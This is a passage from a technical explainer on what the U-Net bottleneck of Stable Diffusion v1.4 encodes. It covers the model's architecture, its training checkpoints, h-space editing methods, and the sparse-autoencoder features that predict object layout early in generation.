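# What the U-Net bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4 encodes

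## What is Stable Diffusion v1.4, and where is its bottleneck?

Stable Diffusion v1.4 is a text-to-image model that takes a short written description, called the prompt, and produces a picture, normally 512 pixels square. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway built it with computing power from Stability AI, which released it to the public in August 2022. It is a diffusion model, so it starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains.

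The part that removes the noise is a U-Net, a neural network that shrinks its input in stages, processes it at a very small size, and then enlarges it again. Each run produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from picture to picture, while the network's weights stay fixed after training. The activations at the smallest size are the bottleneck, and researchers call the space of these activations "h-space".

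Given the prompt "a photo of a doctor", Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates a particular doctor, who looks like a man or a woman, young or old, on the left of the frame or in the middle, though the prompt specifies none of this. Earlier work on face models gave researchers some reason to look for such attributes at the U-Net's bottleneck, and they have since studied v1.4 closely. They do not all mean the same thing by "the bottleneck", so this section first describes how the model is put together.

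### From prompt to picture

In the doctor example, a tokenizer splits the prompt into five tokens, one per word, and adds markers for the beginning and the end. A lookup table gives each token a vector of 768 numbers (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, *P+*, 2023). The text encoder then gives every token a new vector that also reflects the tokens before it. This encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions (the version here is ViT-L/14), and the makers of Stable Diffusion kept it fixed. The U-Net receives one vector per token rather than a single summary of the prompt, so it has a separate vector for "doctor" at every step.

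Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates images in a compressed form called a latent. An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and decompress pictures, divides height and width by eight, so a picture of 3×512×512 numbers (three colour values per pixel) becomes a latent of 4×64×64. That reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384. To make a new picture, the software fills a latent of this size with random noise. If the prompt and settings stay the same, and the sampling method adds no noise of its own, only this starting noise makes one picture of a doctor differ from another.

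The U-Net learned its task on latents to which the training software had added a known amount of noise. Write x₀ for the clean latent and ε for the noise. The noisy latent is then

xₜ = aₜ·x₀ + sₜ·ε

where aₜ and sₜ depend on the noise level t. At the noisiest level xₜ is nearly all ε, and at the cleanest nearly all x₀. The network receives xₜ, the level t and the prompt vectors c, and it predicts ε. Training penalises the difference between that prediction and the noise that actually went in.

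Predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean picture, because the equation can be solved for x₀:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − sₜ·ε̂) / aₜ

Here ε̂ is the noise the network predicts. In DDIM, a common sampling method, each step combines the guess x̂₀ with a somewhat smaller share of the predicted noise and passes the result back to the network. Training used 1,000 noise levels, but generation usually uses only about 50 of them, in order from most to least noisy. The early guesses are vague because the latent is almost all noise, and they sharpen as the noise decreases.

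There is one complication. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. This is classifier-free guidance. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use it in this form:

ε̃ = ε(xₜ, t, c) + ω·[ε(xₜ, t, c) − ε(xₜ, t, ∅)]

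The term in square brackets is the change that the prompt "a photo of a doctor" makes to the prediction, ∅ is the empty prompt, and ω sets how strongly to push that change. The result, ε̃, replaces ε̂ in the step above. The Diffusers software starts from the empty-prompt prediction instead of the prompted one, so its usual guidance scale of 7.5 corresponds to an ω of 6.5. The network can work without a prompt because training left out the caption 10% of the time.

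After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels. As Kvinge, Brown and Godfrey (2023) point out in *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion*, the decoder never receives the prompt, so anything the prompt contributes to the image of the doctor must already be in the latent.

Fifty steps with two passes each produce a hundred bottleneck activations for a single picture, so researchers have to choose which to study.

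### Down and up the U-Net

Within a single run, the activations form a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each position. The length of that list is the number of channels. As the grid shrinks, the list mostly grows:

| Grid | Channels | Numbers in all | Cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 320 | 1,310,720 | 2 on the way down, 3 on the way up |
| 32×32 | 640 | 655,360 | 2 on the way down, 3 on the way up |
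| 16×16 | 1,280 | 327,680 | 2 on the way down, 3 on the way up |
| 8×8 | 1,280 | 81,920 | 1, in the middle |

On the way down, the network applies two residual blocks at each grid size. A residual block is a short stack of convolutions, which combine each position with its neighbours, and it adds the result to its input. At 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16, an attention layer follows each residual block. At 8×8, the two residual blocks have no attention layers. The middle block comes next and consists of a residual block, an attention layer and another residual block. The way up mirrors the way down, but with three residual blocks per size instead of two.

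Cross-attention is the part of an attention layer that brings in the prompt. At each position in the grid, it compares the activations with the vectors of all the tokens and adds a weighted mixture of those vectors, so a position where a face is forming might draw heavily on "doctor". Voynov and colleagues count sixteen cross-attention layers: six on the way down, one in the middle and nine on the way up. The prompt has therefore entered six times before the activations reach the middle, so the bottleneck is not a purely visual code.

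Twelve skip connections, three at each grid size, run directly from the shrinking half of the U-Net to the enlarging half, where each residual block takes in one of them. They let fine detail bypass the bottleneck's 8×8 grid. Schaerf (2025) notes in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that some of the information in a diffusion U-Net goes around the bottleneck, whereas in the older image generators she discusses, one compact vector determined practically the whole picture.

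The bottleneck has 8×8 positions with 1,280 channels each. It is the smallest stage of the U-Net, with a sixteenth as many values as the largest, but it still holds five times as many as the input latent. Each of its 64 positions corresponds to a square of 64×64 pixels in the finished picture, and Schaerf describes the top-left vector as holding mainly information about the top left of the image. The correspondence is only approximate because the convolutions and attention layers on the way down have already mixed information between positions.

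### One name, several tensors

A tensor is an array of numbers with a fixed shape. Several tensors in v1.4 have the shape 1,280×8×8, and papers on "the bottleneck" do not all study the same one.

Some notation makes the differences easier to see. Let d be what arrives from the last stage of the way down. The middle block computes

u = R₁(d), then m = R₂(u + Δ)

where R₁ and R₂ are its two residual blocks and Δ is the update that the attention layer adds in between. The output m then starts on the way up.

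Kwon and colleagues, who named h-space in their work on earlier diffusion models without prompts, treat m, the output of the middle block, as the bottleneck. SCALEX, a later method for exploring h-space, does too. Tinaz and colleagues record Δ, the difference between the output and the input of the middle attention layer. Kvinge and colleagues record an intermediate result in the computation of d, at a nonlinearity (a simple function applied to every number) inside the second residual block of the last down stage. They say that the output of other layers could also be called the "bottleneck".

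These choices affect what a study can find. Δ contains only what the attention layer contributes. A property absent from Δ may still be present in u, which the layer leaves in place, and so reach m. Failing to find the doctor's age in Δ would therefore be weak evidence that it is absent from m.

The location plausibly matters for one result from Kvinge and colleagues. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of their activations, roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary between pictures, and found that it rises again towards the end of generation. They traced the rise to the time-step embedding, the signal that gives the network its input's noise level, because the rise continued even when they froze the U-Net's input after step 40. Residual blocks receive that signal directly but the attention layer does not, so it is an open question whether Δ would show the same rise.

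The path an edit takes also depends on where it is made. A change to m goes straight into the enlarging half, while a change to Δ first passes through R₂, which can dampen or distort it. A change at the place that Kvinge and colleagues recorded would travel through both the middle block and the skip connection from d. A vector from any of these places has the right number of channels to be added at any other, but it may not represent the same attribute there.

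The studies also differ in which of the hundred activations they use. Kvinge and colleagues recorded all 50 steps in a tensor of shape 2×1280×8×8, where the 2 is consistent with the two passes of guidance. Tinaz and colleagues used three steps (early, middle and final) and focused on the pass with the prompt because they expected it to align better with concepts people recognise. Two papers can therefore disagree about "the bottleneck" without contradicting each other, and a finding they share is stronger evidence because it holds across different tensors.

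### Training, release and the relation to v1.5

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which covered an early release to researchers, credited Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the project. The public release followed on 22 August 2022. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) saw one crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E: "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a strong enough graphics card could download the weights and run them.

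Rombach and Esser also wrote the model card, the document that describes a model's training and its known faults. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, training went through several checkpoints, or saved versions:

- v1.1 began from random weights and trained for 237,000 steps at 256×256 pixels on LAION-2B(en), a collection of about two billion web pictures with English captions, then for 194,000 steps at 512×512 on high-resolution pictures.
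- v1.2 continued from v1.1 for 515,000 steps on pictures that had passed filters for size, predicted visual appeal and watermarks.
- v1.4 continued from v1.2 for 225,000 steps on a set with the name "laion-aesthetics v2 5+", with 10% of the captions left out.

That makes 1,171,000 steps in all. The CompVis *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, from the Munich group's page, has the same figures. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* labels v1.4 "470k", which does not match them, but the card is the better authority because it comes from the people who trained the model.

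Many of the results on the bottleneck come from v1.5. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, v1.4 and v1.5 both resumed from v1.2, on the same data and with the same share of captions left out. v1.4 trained for another 225,000 steps and v1.5 for another 595,000, so the two versions share only their first 946,000 steps. Their architecture is the same, so a layer name refers to the same place in both, and a broad finding on v1.5 (for example, that some attribute is readable at the bottleneck) probably holds for v1.4 as well. But their weights differ, so a particular vector that researchers extracted from one model needs a fresh test in the other.

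In the v1.4 model card, Rombach and Esser write that the model cannot render legible text, struggles with arrangements such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere, and may generate faces and people badly. They left duplicates in the training data and observed some memorisation of duplicated pictures. They attribute the model's bias to captions that are mostly in English, and write that "white and western cultures are often set as the default". They give no measurements of this bias, so the card is a reason to examine the doctor's appearance but is not evidence about the bottleneck.

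Stable Diffusion v1.4 is old and rather weak by the standards of 2026. Researchers still use it partly because it is open, so they can study its activations, which they couldn't do through a service that returns only finished pictures. It is also small enough to run on a good home computer. Its U-Net has about 860 million parameters, and Stability AI put the model's memory use at 6.9 GB. Tinaz and colleagues say they chose it for its "widespread use", which also lets researchers compare new results on v1.4 with several years of older ones.

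### Reading information out, and showing that the model uses it

Most of the studies rely on a few tools, including the linear probe, a linear model that researchers train to predict some property from activations. For the doctor, the property might be perceived gender. The figure in the finished image has no gender of its own, so perceived gender means the label that a classifier or a human annotator gives it.

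A direction is a vector in activation space meant to represent one attribute. One way to get a direction is to average the activations for pictures with the attribute and subtract the average for pictures without it.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, much simpler network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A feature is a dictionary entry together with the pattern of where and when it is active, and researchers work out afterwards what it seems to respond to. Tinaz and colleagues apply their SAEs to each of the 64 positions separately, so their features have a location in the picture.

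Researchers use all of these methods to read information out. If a probe at the bottleneck predicted the doctor's perceived gender nearly every time, the information would certainly be there, but the enlarging half of the U-Net might not use it. It might rely instead on the skip connections or the nine cross-attention layers still to come. For this reason, Tinaz and colleagues state that their own predictions of image layout from SAE features are correlational.

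To test for use, researchers need an intervention: they change an activation during generation and see what changes in the picture. In the simplest version they add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h,

h′ = h + β·v

and compare the result with the picture that the same starting noise gives without the edit. If the doctor now looks like a woman where before she looked like a man, the edit caused it.

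Interventions can still overstate or understate the bottleneck's role. A large enough β may push the network into a state it would never reach on its own. In that case, a change in the image shows only that the bottleneck *can* steer the attribute, not that it normally does. If the image doesn't change, the model may still use the bottleneck for that attribute, with a skip connection supplying the same information.

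## Why do researchers look for meaning in the bottleneck?

Interest in the bottleneck began with an intervention of this kind. Two months after the public release of v1.4, *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) reported that adding a suitable vector to the bottleneck activations during generation could edit a picture, for example by making a face smile, without retraining the model.

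Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, make each picture from one compact vector. Researchers had already found directions in the space of those vectors that change pose, age and gender. Diffusion models seemed to have no comparable space. Editing their starting noise tends to distort the picture or change the wrong thing. Kwon and colleagues proposed that the bottleneck could serve as such a space.

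Their models took no text prompts, and each generated a single kind of picture: celebrity faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms, or faces from works of art. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates a very wide range of pictures from text prompts, so their results are a reason to study its bottleneck but don't establish what it encodes.

### The asymmetric reverse process

The method changes one part of the DDIM step and leaves the other alone. In the notation of the previous section, the step is

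xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁·Pₜ(ε̂) + Dₜ(ε̂)

where Pₜ(ε̂) = (xₜ − sₜ·ε̂) / aₜ is the guess at the clean image, and Dₜ(ε̂) = sₜ₋₁·ε̂ puts some of the predicted noise back, so it points towards the noisy image again. Both terms use the same predicted noise ε̂.

A detailed Korean-language summary of the paper, which has the same title, *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, explains why this is awkward for editing. Suppose an edit changes the predicted noise by Δε in both terms. The next image then changes by

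(sₜ₋₁ − aₜ₋₁·sₜ/aₜ)·Δε

The two quantities in the bracket are almost equal, because neighbouring steps have almost the same noise level. For instance, if aₜ is 0.70, aₜ₋₁ is 0.72, and the squares of a and s add up to 1, the bracket is about −0.04. If the edit reaches only Pₜ, the factor is about −0.73, eighteen times as large.

Kwon and colleagues therefore shift the bottleneck only for the first term:

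xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁·Pₜ(ε(xₜ | hₜ + Δhₜ)) + Dₜ(ε(xₜ | hₜ))

Here hₜ is the bottleneck activation at step t and Δhₜ is the shift. In practice, each edited step goes as follows:

1. The software runs the U-Net on xₜ as usual and keeps the predicted noise.
2. It runs the U-Net on the same xₜ again, this time adding Δhₜ at the bottleneck, and keeps the second prediction.
3. It computes the clean image from the second prediction and the term that points back to the noisy image from the first.
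4. It adds the two terms and passes the result to the next step.

To edit a real photograph, the software first runs DDIM in reverse to find the starting noise that reproduces it. It then applies the shift only early in generation, when the model determines the picture's broad content. Kwon and colleagues stopped the shift once the model's estimate of the finished picture came within 0.33 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Turning a face into a Pixar-style cartoon requires applying the shift for longer than adding a smile does.

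They found the shifts themselves with CLIP. A small extra network takes in hₜ and the step and outputs Δhₜ. Its training penalises the quantity

1 − (ΔI·ΔT) / (‖ΔI‖·‖ΔT‖)

where ΔI is the change in CLIP's vector for the picture and ΔT is the change in its vector for the description, say from "face" to "smiling face". A second penalty discourages unnecessary changes to the picture. So language did guide the search for directions, even though the image model never received any text.

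The asymmetry may not be necessary. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, repeat the original claim that shifting the bottleneck in both terms changes the result very little. But Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, shifted both terms and still got clear edits. The asymmetric version gave stronger edits, but the two versions produced very similar images once they adjusted the size of the shift. This makes sense because the cancellation applies to a single step, and small changes in the same direction can add up over a whole run. The asymmetric process is therefore best seen as a way to amplify edits using a second pass through the U-Net, and the case for finding meaning in the bottleneck doesn't depend on it.

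### Four claimed properties

Kwon and colleagues claimed that the bottleneck has four properties: homogeneity, linearity, robustness and consistency across steps. For two of these properties, they ran the same test on the predicted noise for comparison.

Homogeneity means that the same shift in the bottleneck produces the same change in different images. In "Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space", a shift optimised to add a smile to one photograph also made the people in other photographs smile. A shift to the predicted noise, optimised in the same way, distorted the other photographs.

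Linearity means the size of the shift, Δh, controls the size of the change in the image. Doubling or tripling Δh strengthened the attribute, and reversing its sign weakened or reversed the attribute, although training had never included negative shifts. Adding the shifts for several attributes together produced images with all of those attributes.

To test robustness, they added random noise to the bottleneck. A little noise made almost no difference, and a lot changed the picture's content without distorting it much. Adding random noise to the predicted noise, however, damaged the picture badly. Haas and colleagues got a less favourable result when they shifted the bottleneck of a face model along random directions. Small shifts did little, but larger ones quickly degraded the image. The bottleneck may tolerate more disturbance than the output does, but only to a limited extent.

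Consistency across steps means that one attribute needs nearly the same shift at every step. Kwon and colleagues averaged the shifts over many images to get one mean shift per step, then averaged those over the Tₑ steps of the editing interval:

Δh_global = (1/Tₑ)·Σₜ Δhₜ_mean

Using this single vector throughout gave similar edits, though they kept the separate shifts for the best quality.

The last property applies to the shifts and may not hold for the activations that the model itself produces. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) notes that a carefully trained direction can stay consistent across steps, but that vectors taken straight from the bottleneck are noisy and vary from step to step. Its method avoids this problem by switching to a faster type of model and saving only the first step. *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) similarly describes a diffusion model as having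 a separate latent space at every step, whereas a GAN has only one.

*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applies the asymmetric process to a latent diffusion model, the same type of model as Stable Diffusion. It reports that pictures by different artists form separate clusters at the bottleneck at every noise level it examines. This later result looks more favourable to consistency, but it doesn't show that one vector represents an artist at every noise level, because the clusters can remain separate even if their positions change from one level to the next.

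### Finding directions without training one per attribute

Kwon and colleagues had to train a new shift for each attribute they described in text. Haas and colleagues looked for directions without using text, in a model trained on 256×256 pictures of celebrity faces. They first used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data varies most. They generated many faces, recorded the bottleneck activations at every step, and computed the principal components separately for each step. To edit a face, they added the component of the same rank at every step, such as the second component.

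Several of these components changed the pose, age, smile or perceived gender of the face. Random directions of the same length did not, so the result doesn't simply come from pushing the activations hard enough. PCA mostly found changes to the whole face, however. For local changes, Haas and colleagues turned to the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one set of numbers affects another:

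Jₜ = ∂ε(xₜ, hₜ) / ∂hₜ

The top right singular vectors of Jₜ are the directions in the bottleneck that change the predicted noise most. Since xₜ stays fixed, these directions also change the clean guess most. For this model the full matrix would have about 6.4 billion entries, so Haas and colleagues found these directions by repeated multiplication, without storing the matrix. The resulting edits opened and closed the eyes and mouth or raised the eyebrows. A direction computed from one face had a similar effect on others. The researchers could also use a mask to restrict the search to one region of the picture.

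Neither method labels the directions it finds. *SCALEX* (2025) points out that someone has to look at the edited pictures and decide what each direction means, which makes large-scale analysis difficult.

Haas and colleagues also tried simple vector arithmetic. They subtracted the bottleneck activations for a face without a smile from those for a smiling face, and added a fifth of the difference to the activations for a third face, which then smiled. Averaging these differences over several pairs gives a more reliable direction. A few labelled examples were enough to find a smile direction at the bottleneck, while the same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200. This is fairly direct evidence that the attribute has a simpler form at the bottleneck than in the noise.

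A direction that adds an attribute may still bring others with it. Haas and colleagues used CLIP to score the edited faces and found that their glasses direction changed the score for glasses by 0.32, but for age by 0.68 and for gender by 0.66. In the training pictures, glasses probably went together with age and gender. They corrected for this by removing from one direction v₁ its overlap with another direction v₂:

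v₁ − (⟨v₁, v₂⟩ / ‖v₂‖²)·v₂

After the overlap with the other attributes was removed, the glasses direction changed the score for glasses by 0.38, for age by 0.13 and for gender by 0.07. But its effect on the score for wearing a hat rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Some of this increase may come from CLIP's own associations, but it is still hard to say that the corrected vector represents only glasses.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, used a Jacobian for a different part of the network. Theirs describes how the bottleneck responds to changes in the noisy image:

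Jₜ′ = ∂hₜ / ∂xₜ

A small step v in the noisy image xₜ moves the bottleneck by about Jₜ′·v, so ‖Jₜ′·v‖ is a new measure of the step's length, which the paper calls the "pullback metric". The top right singular vectors of Jₜ′ are the changes to the noisy image that move the bottleneck most. Park and colleagues used them to edit pictures by moving xₜ itself at chosen timesteps. An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), describes the space of noisy images as warped. According to Haas and colleagues, that version summed the bottleneck over its positions before computing the Jacobian, which discards information about where things are in the picture.

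Park and colleagues also applied their method to Stable Diffusion, where xₜ is the noisy latent. This brings the work closer to v1.4, but the edit enters at the start of the U-Net and reaches the output through both the bottleneck and the skip connections. Successful edits show that the changes the bottleneck responds to most are often meaningful, but not that the bottleneck passes them on to the picture.

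### The size of the bottleneck

A common argument for looking at the bottleneck is that a narrow layer has room only for the essentials. The Korean summary gives it as part of the reason for choosing this layer, and it has some force for the face models. It doesn't carry over to v1.4:

| Model | Input to the U-Net | Bottleneck | Bottleneck compared with input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues' face model | 3×256×256 = 196,608 | 512×8×8 = 32,768 | One sixth the size |
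| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 4×64×64 = 16,384 | 1,280×8×8 = 81,920 | Five times the size |

The v1.4 bottleneck is narrow only in its grid size. It holds almost ten times fewer values than the finished picture's pixels do, but the autoencoder is responsible for that compression. The bottleneck's size doesn't force the network to form a compact summary there, though training might still lead it to do so.

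Even a much smaller bottleneck would not have to hold everything about the image, because the skip connections carry information around it. Haas and colleagues say the bottleneck is "not a complete latent representation" of the image. They swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every denoising step while keeping each face's starting noise. Perceived gender and other broad attributes moved with the activations, but the backgrounds did not.

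Jeong and colleagues ran a similar test on real photographs. When they replaced the bottleneck activations for one picture with those for another, the person from the second picture appeared with the colours and background of the first. This is some of the best evidence that the bottleneck affects what a face model generates. But the test doesn't cleanly separate the bottleneck from the skip connections, because the first edited step changes the noisy image, and the skip connections then carry some of the swap's effect in later steps.

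The swapped pictures were also badly distorted. Jeong and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the bottleneck and the skip connection that joins it on the way up. Within one picture, the overall sizes of the two activations had a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more, and the relation was strongest early in generation. Between different pictures the correlation was about zero. They got better results by blending the two bottlenecks gradually and rescaling the new one to the size of the old:

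h̃ₜ = Slerp(hₜ, (‖hₜ‖ / ‖hₜ_content‖)·hₜ_content, γ)

Slerp interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The activation hₜ_content comes from the picture that supplies the person, and γ sets its share in the blend. The enlarging half of the U-Net evidently depends on the bottleneck and the skip connections being compatible, so a distorted picture after an edit may only mean that they no longer are.

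### What still favours the bottleneck

The stronger reasons concern spatial context and noise. Each position at the bottleneck can draw on a large part of the picture, because the downsampling layers have mixed information across positions. Recognising a face as smiling, or a room as a bedroom, requires that kind of context. *Hierarchical Diffusion Autoencoders and Disentangled Image Manipulation* (2024) starts from the same general idea, that low-resolution activations contain structure, layout and abstract attributes while high-resolution ones contain colour and texture. But the paper uses this idea to motivate the design of a different model, so it is weak evidence about v1.4.

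The argument about noise is more exact. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, consider a convolution that replaces a patch of the image with a weighted sum. If the noise at each position is independent and has standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation

σ·√(Σᵢⱼ λᵢⱼ²)

where the λᵢⱼ are the weights. A plain average over a 2×2 patch has four weights of one quarter, so it halves the noise. If the patch has a uniform colour, the average leaves that colour unchanged, and the picture gains on the noise. Lim and colleagues measured mean values of 0.2036 and 0.1509 for the square root in the two downsampling layers of SDXL, a later and larger Stable Diffusion model. They conclude that the U-Net reduces noise and concentrates the content of the picture on the way to the bottleneck.

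Their proof covers only the first half of that conclusion. Small weights can shrink the picture along with the noise, which leaves the picture no clearer. The formula also omits the sum over hundreds of channels, the nonlinearities, and the fact that noise is no longer independent after the first layer mixes it. Averaging probably does help the network in the early steps, when the latent is almost all noise, but how much it helps in v1.4 is an open question.

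Noise reduction is also not unique to the bottleneck. Lim and colleagues prove a similar result for attention: a weighted average over N positions can reduce the noise by a factor of up to √N. The largest possible reduction is a factor of 8 at the 8×8 bottleneck of v1.4 and a factor of 64 at the 64×64 layers. Real attention layers rarely average evenly enough to reach these limits, but this argument alone is not a reason to prefer the bottleneck.

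Lim and colleagues' experiments give somewhat better support for focusing on the bottleneck. They tried to suppress visual faults by correcting unusual activations in different parts of the U-Net. Corrections at the bottleneck reduced the abnormal behaviour in the faulty regions, while corrections to the skip connections or the enlarging half made it worse. However, scaling the skip connections or the enlarging half early in generation also changed the picture's content. The bottleneck may therefore be a convenient place to intervene without being the only part of the U-Net that determines content.

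The best reason to study the bottleneck is that edits made there have worked. Kwon and colleagues tried other layers of their U-Net. Shifts before the bottleneck had little effect, and shifts after it tended to change the picture too much or distort it. Researchers have since intervened on v1.4's own bottleneck features and edited perceived gender and age in Stable Diffusion. V1.4 differs from the models in the original studies in three ways that affect how far the earlier results apply.

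The face models had to get the content of the picture from the noisy image alone. In v1.4, the prompt also contributes, both before and after the bottleneck. Even if a shift at the bottleneck made the doctor look like a baker, the cross-attention layers in the decoder would still use the word "doctor".

The face models were also trained on aligned faces. Haas and colleagues' directions have separate values for each of the 64 positions, so a smile direction could rely on the mouth being in about the same place every time. Their PCA and Jacobian directions were harder to interpret in models for churches and bedrooms. Pictures from v1.4 vary far more, so a direction computed from doctors in the middle of the frame may not work for a doctor on the left.

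Finally, v1.4 uses classifier-free guidance, which none of the face models needed. If a shift at the bottleneck changes the predicted noise by the same amount δ in the passes with and without the prompt, the difference between them stays the same and the final prediction changes by δ. If the shift is applied only in the pass with the prompt, the final prediction changes by (1 + ω)·δ, or 7.5·δ at the usual setting. The same vector at the same nominal strength can therefore produce a mild edit in one study and a drastic one in another.

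## What do bottleneck features reveal about objects, layout and style?

Tinaz and colleagues made the most detailed study of v1.4's own bottleneck. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on pictures generated with prompts and guidance. Each SAE has a dictionary of thousands of features, so the study didn't have to look for one direction at a time. They examined where the features are active, how early they predict a picture's layout, and what changes when an edit strengthens or weakens them. The study covers objects, layout and style, but not the gender or age of people such as the doctor.

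### Training the autoencoders

Tinaz and colleagues took 200,000 prompts from LAION-COCO, a large set of machine-written captions for web pictures. (A shorter workshop version of the study used 1.5 million.) For each prompt, they ran v1.4 for 50 DDIM steps and saved Δ, the update from the middle attention layer, at the first, middle and last steps. At each of these steps, one picture gives 64 vectors of 1,280 numbers, so the 200,000 pictures give 12.8 million vectors for training a bottleneck SAE.

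Write x for one of these vectors. The SAE computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc·(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b

The matrix W_enc turns the 1,280 numbers into 5,120 scores, one per feature. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest, where k is 10 or 20. The second line rebuilds x from the scores that remain. If f_c is the column of W_dec that belongs to feature c, the same line reads

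x̂ = b + Σ z_c·f_c

where at most k of the coefficients z_c are not zero.

The dictionary has four times as many features as the activation has channels. This choice is based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few are present at a time.

Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². With this term alone, some features would stop firing, so a second, smaller term makes the 256 features that have been inactive longest reconstruct part of the remaining error. Neither term depends on whether people can interpret the features.

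Tinaz and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every combination of block, step, guidance pass and k, including 12 for the bottleneck. Features from different steps therefore don't correspond, and researchers have to match them afterwards. *SAeUron* (2025), a method for removing unwanted concepts from Stable Diffusion's pictures, instead trains a single SAE on activations from all steps.

A basic check on an SAE is its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions reproduce. A perfect copy would score 100%, and always returning the average activation would score 0%. The bottleneck SAEs scored as follows:

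| Step | With prompt, 10 active | With prompt, 20 active | Empty prompt, 20 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.4% | 63.3% | 72.6% |
| Middle | 50.9% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| Last | 50.5% | 57.3% | 57.6% |

Even with 20 active features, the SAEs explain only 57% to 63% of the variance when the prompt is on, six or seven points more than with 10. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) reports a similar result at the bottleneck of SDXL, about 55% with 20 active features. The unexplained variance may well contain meaningful information. Leaving out an attribute that changes the activations only slightly adds little to the error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to learn a feature for it. The doctor's age, for example, may still be in Δ even if no feature represents it.

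### Labelling features by overlap

An SAE's features come without names. A common way to name a feature is to collect the captions of the pictures that activate it most and have a language model summarise them. Tinaz and colleagues used image-recognition models instead, because language models make mistakes about counting and spatial relations, sometimes mention objects that are not there, and give different answers depending on how the request is worded. Using a language model is also impractical for large numbers of pictures.

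They generated pictures from another 40,000 captions. For each picture, one model proposed tags, a second located the tagged objects, and a third traced their outlines. The result is a mask for each object, meaning the area it covers. Each feature also has a map, made up of its coefficient z_c at each of the 64 positions. They scaled the map to run from 0 to 1 and counted every position above 0.1 as active. Then they compared the active area A with an object's mask B by intersection over union (IoU):

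IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

The IoU is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Suppose a dog fills a 4×4 block of the grid and a feature is active in another 4×4 block, two columns to the right. The blocks share 8 positions and together cover 24, so the IoU is one third. The feature would not get the label "dog", because the threshold is 0.5.

A feature can have several labels from different pictures. One feature in a layer just after the bottleneck has lawn, golf course, grass and football field among its labels, so it probably responds to a stretch of grass. Often it is less clear what a feature responds to. A feature that covers dogs could respond to fur, to animals in general, or to whatever is in the foreground. *CASL* (2026) makes the related criticism of SAEs for images that smiling involves changes to the mouth, cheeks and eyes, so it is unclear which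 feature should count as the smile.

The coarse grid also limits the labels. An object that fills less than half of one position's 64×64-pixel square can hardly reach an IoU of 0.5, so the doctor's white coat could supply a label much more easily than a pair of earrings could.

Most features that Tinaz and colleagues looked at were active on one kind of object or surface, and several often covered the same region. In one picture, a number of features were active on the food in a bowl. The researchers suggest that such features might stand for different properties, such as "food" and "round". Other features were active more or less evenly across the whole picture and seemed to capture its style or setting.

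Some features fired only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that these features are a side effect of training, and that an SAE may use them to reduce the remaining error when it can't find enough meaningful features in a picture. Even if that explains why the SAE has them, the model's update must contain some information about absolute position. The SAE applies the same weights at every position and never receives the position's coordinates, so a feature can fire in just one corner only if the activations there differ from the rest in some regular way.

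### Predicting the layout during the first step

Tinaz and colleagues used these labels to try to predict where an object would appear before the model had finished the picture. To locate a dog, they took the most active features at each position and looked up their labels. They turned the labels into vectors with Word2Vec, which gives related words similar vectors, and marked the positions whose vectors were close enough to the one for "dog". They did this for the nouns in 5,000 new captions and compared each predicted area with the object's mask in the finished picture. They excluded nouns whose objects the recognition models couldn't find in the picture.

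Bottleneck features from the first step gave a mean IoU of about 0.26. For two areas of equal size, that is an overlap of about 41% of each area. The prediction is rough, but it uses features from halfway through the first of 50 steps. Even at the end of that step, the model's estimate of the clean image, x̂₀, shows nothing recognisable.

In a sense, the prompt and the starting noise have already fixed the layout at this point. The experiment shows that a simple calculation on the bottleneck can recover part of it without running the other 49 steps.

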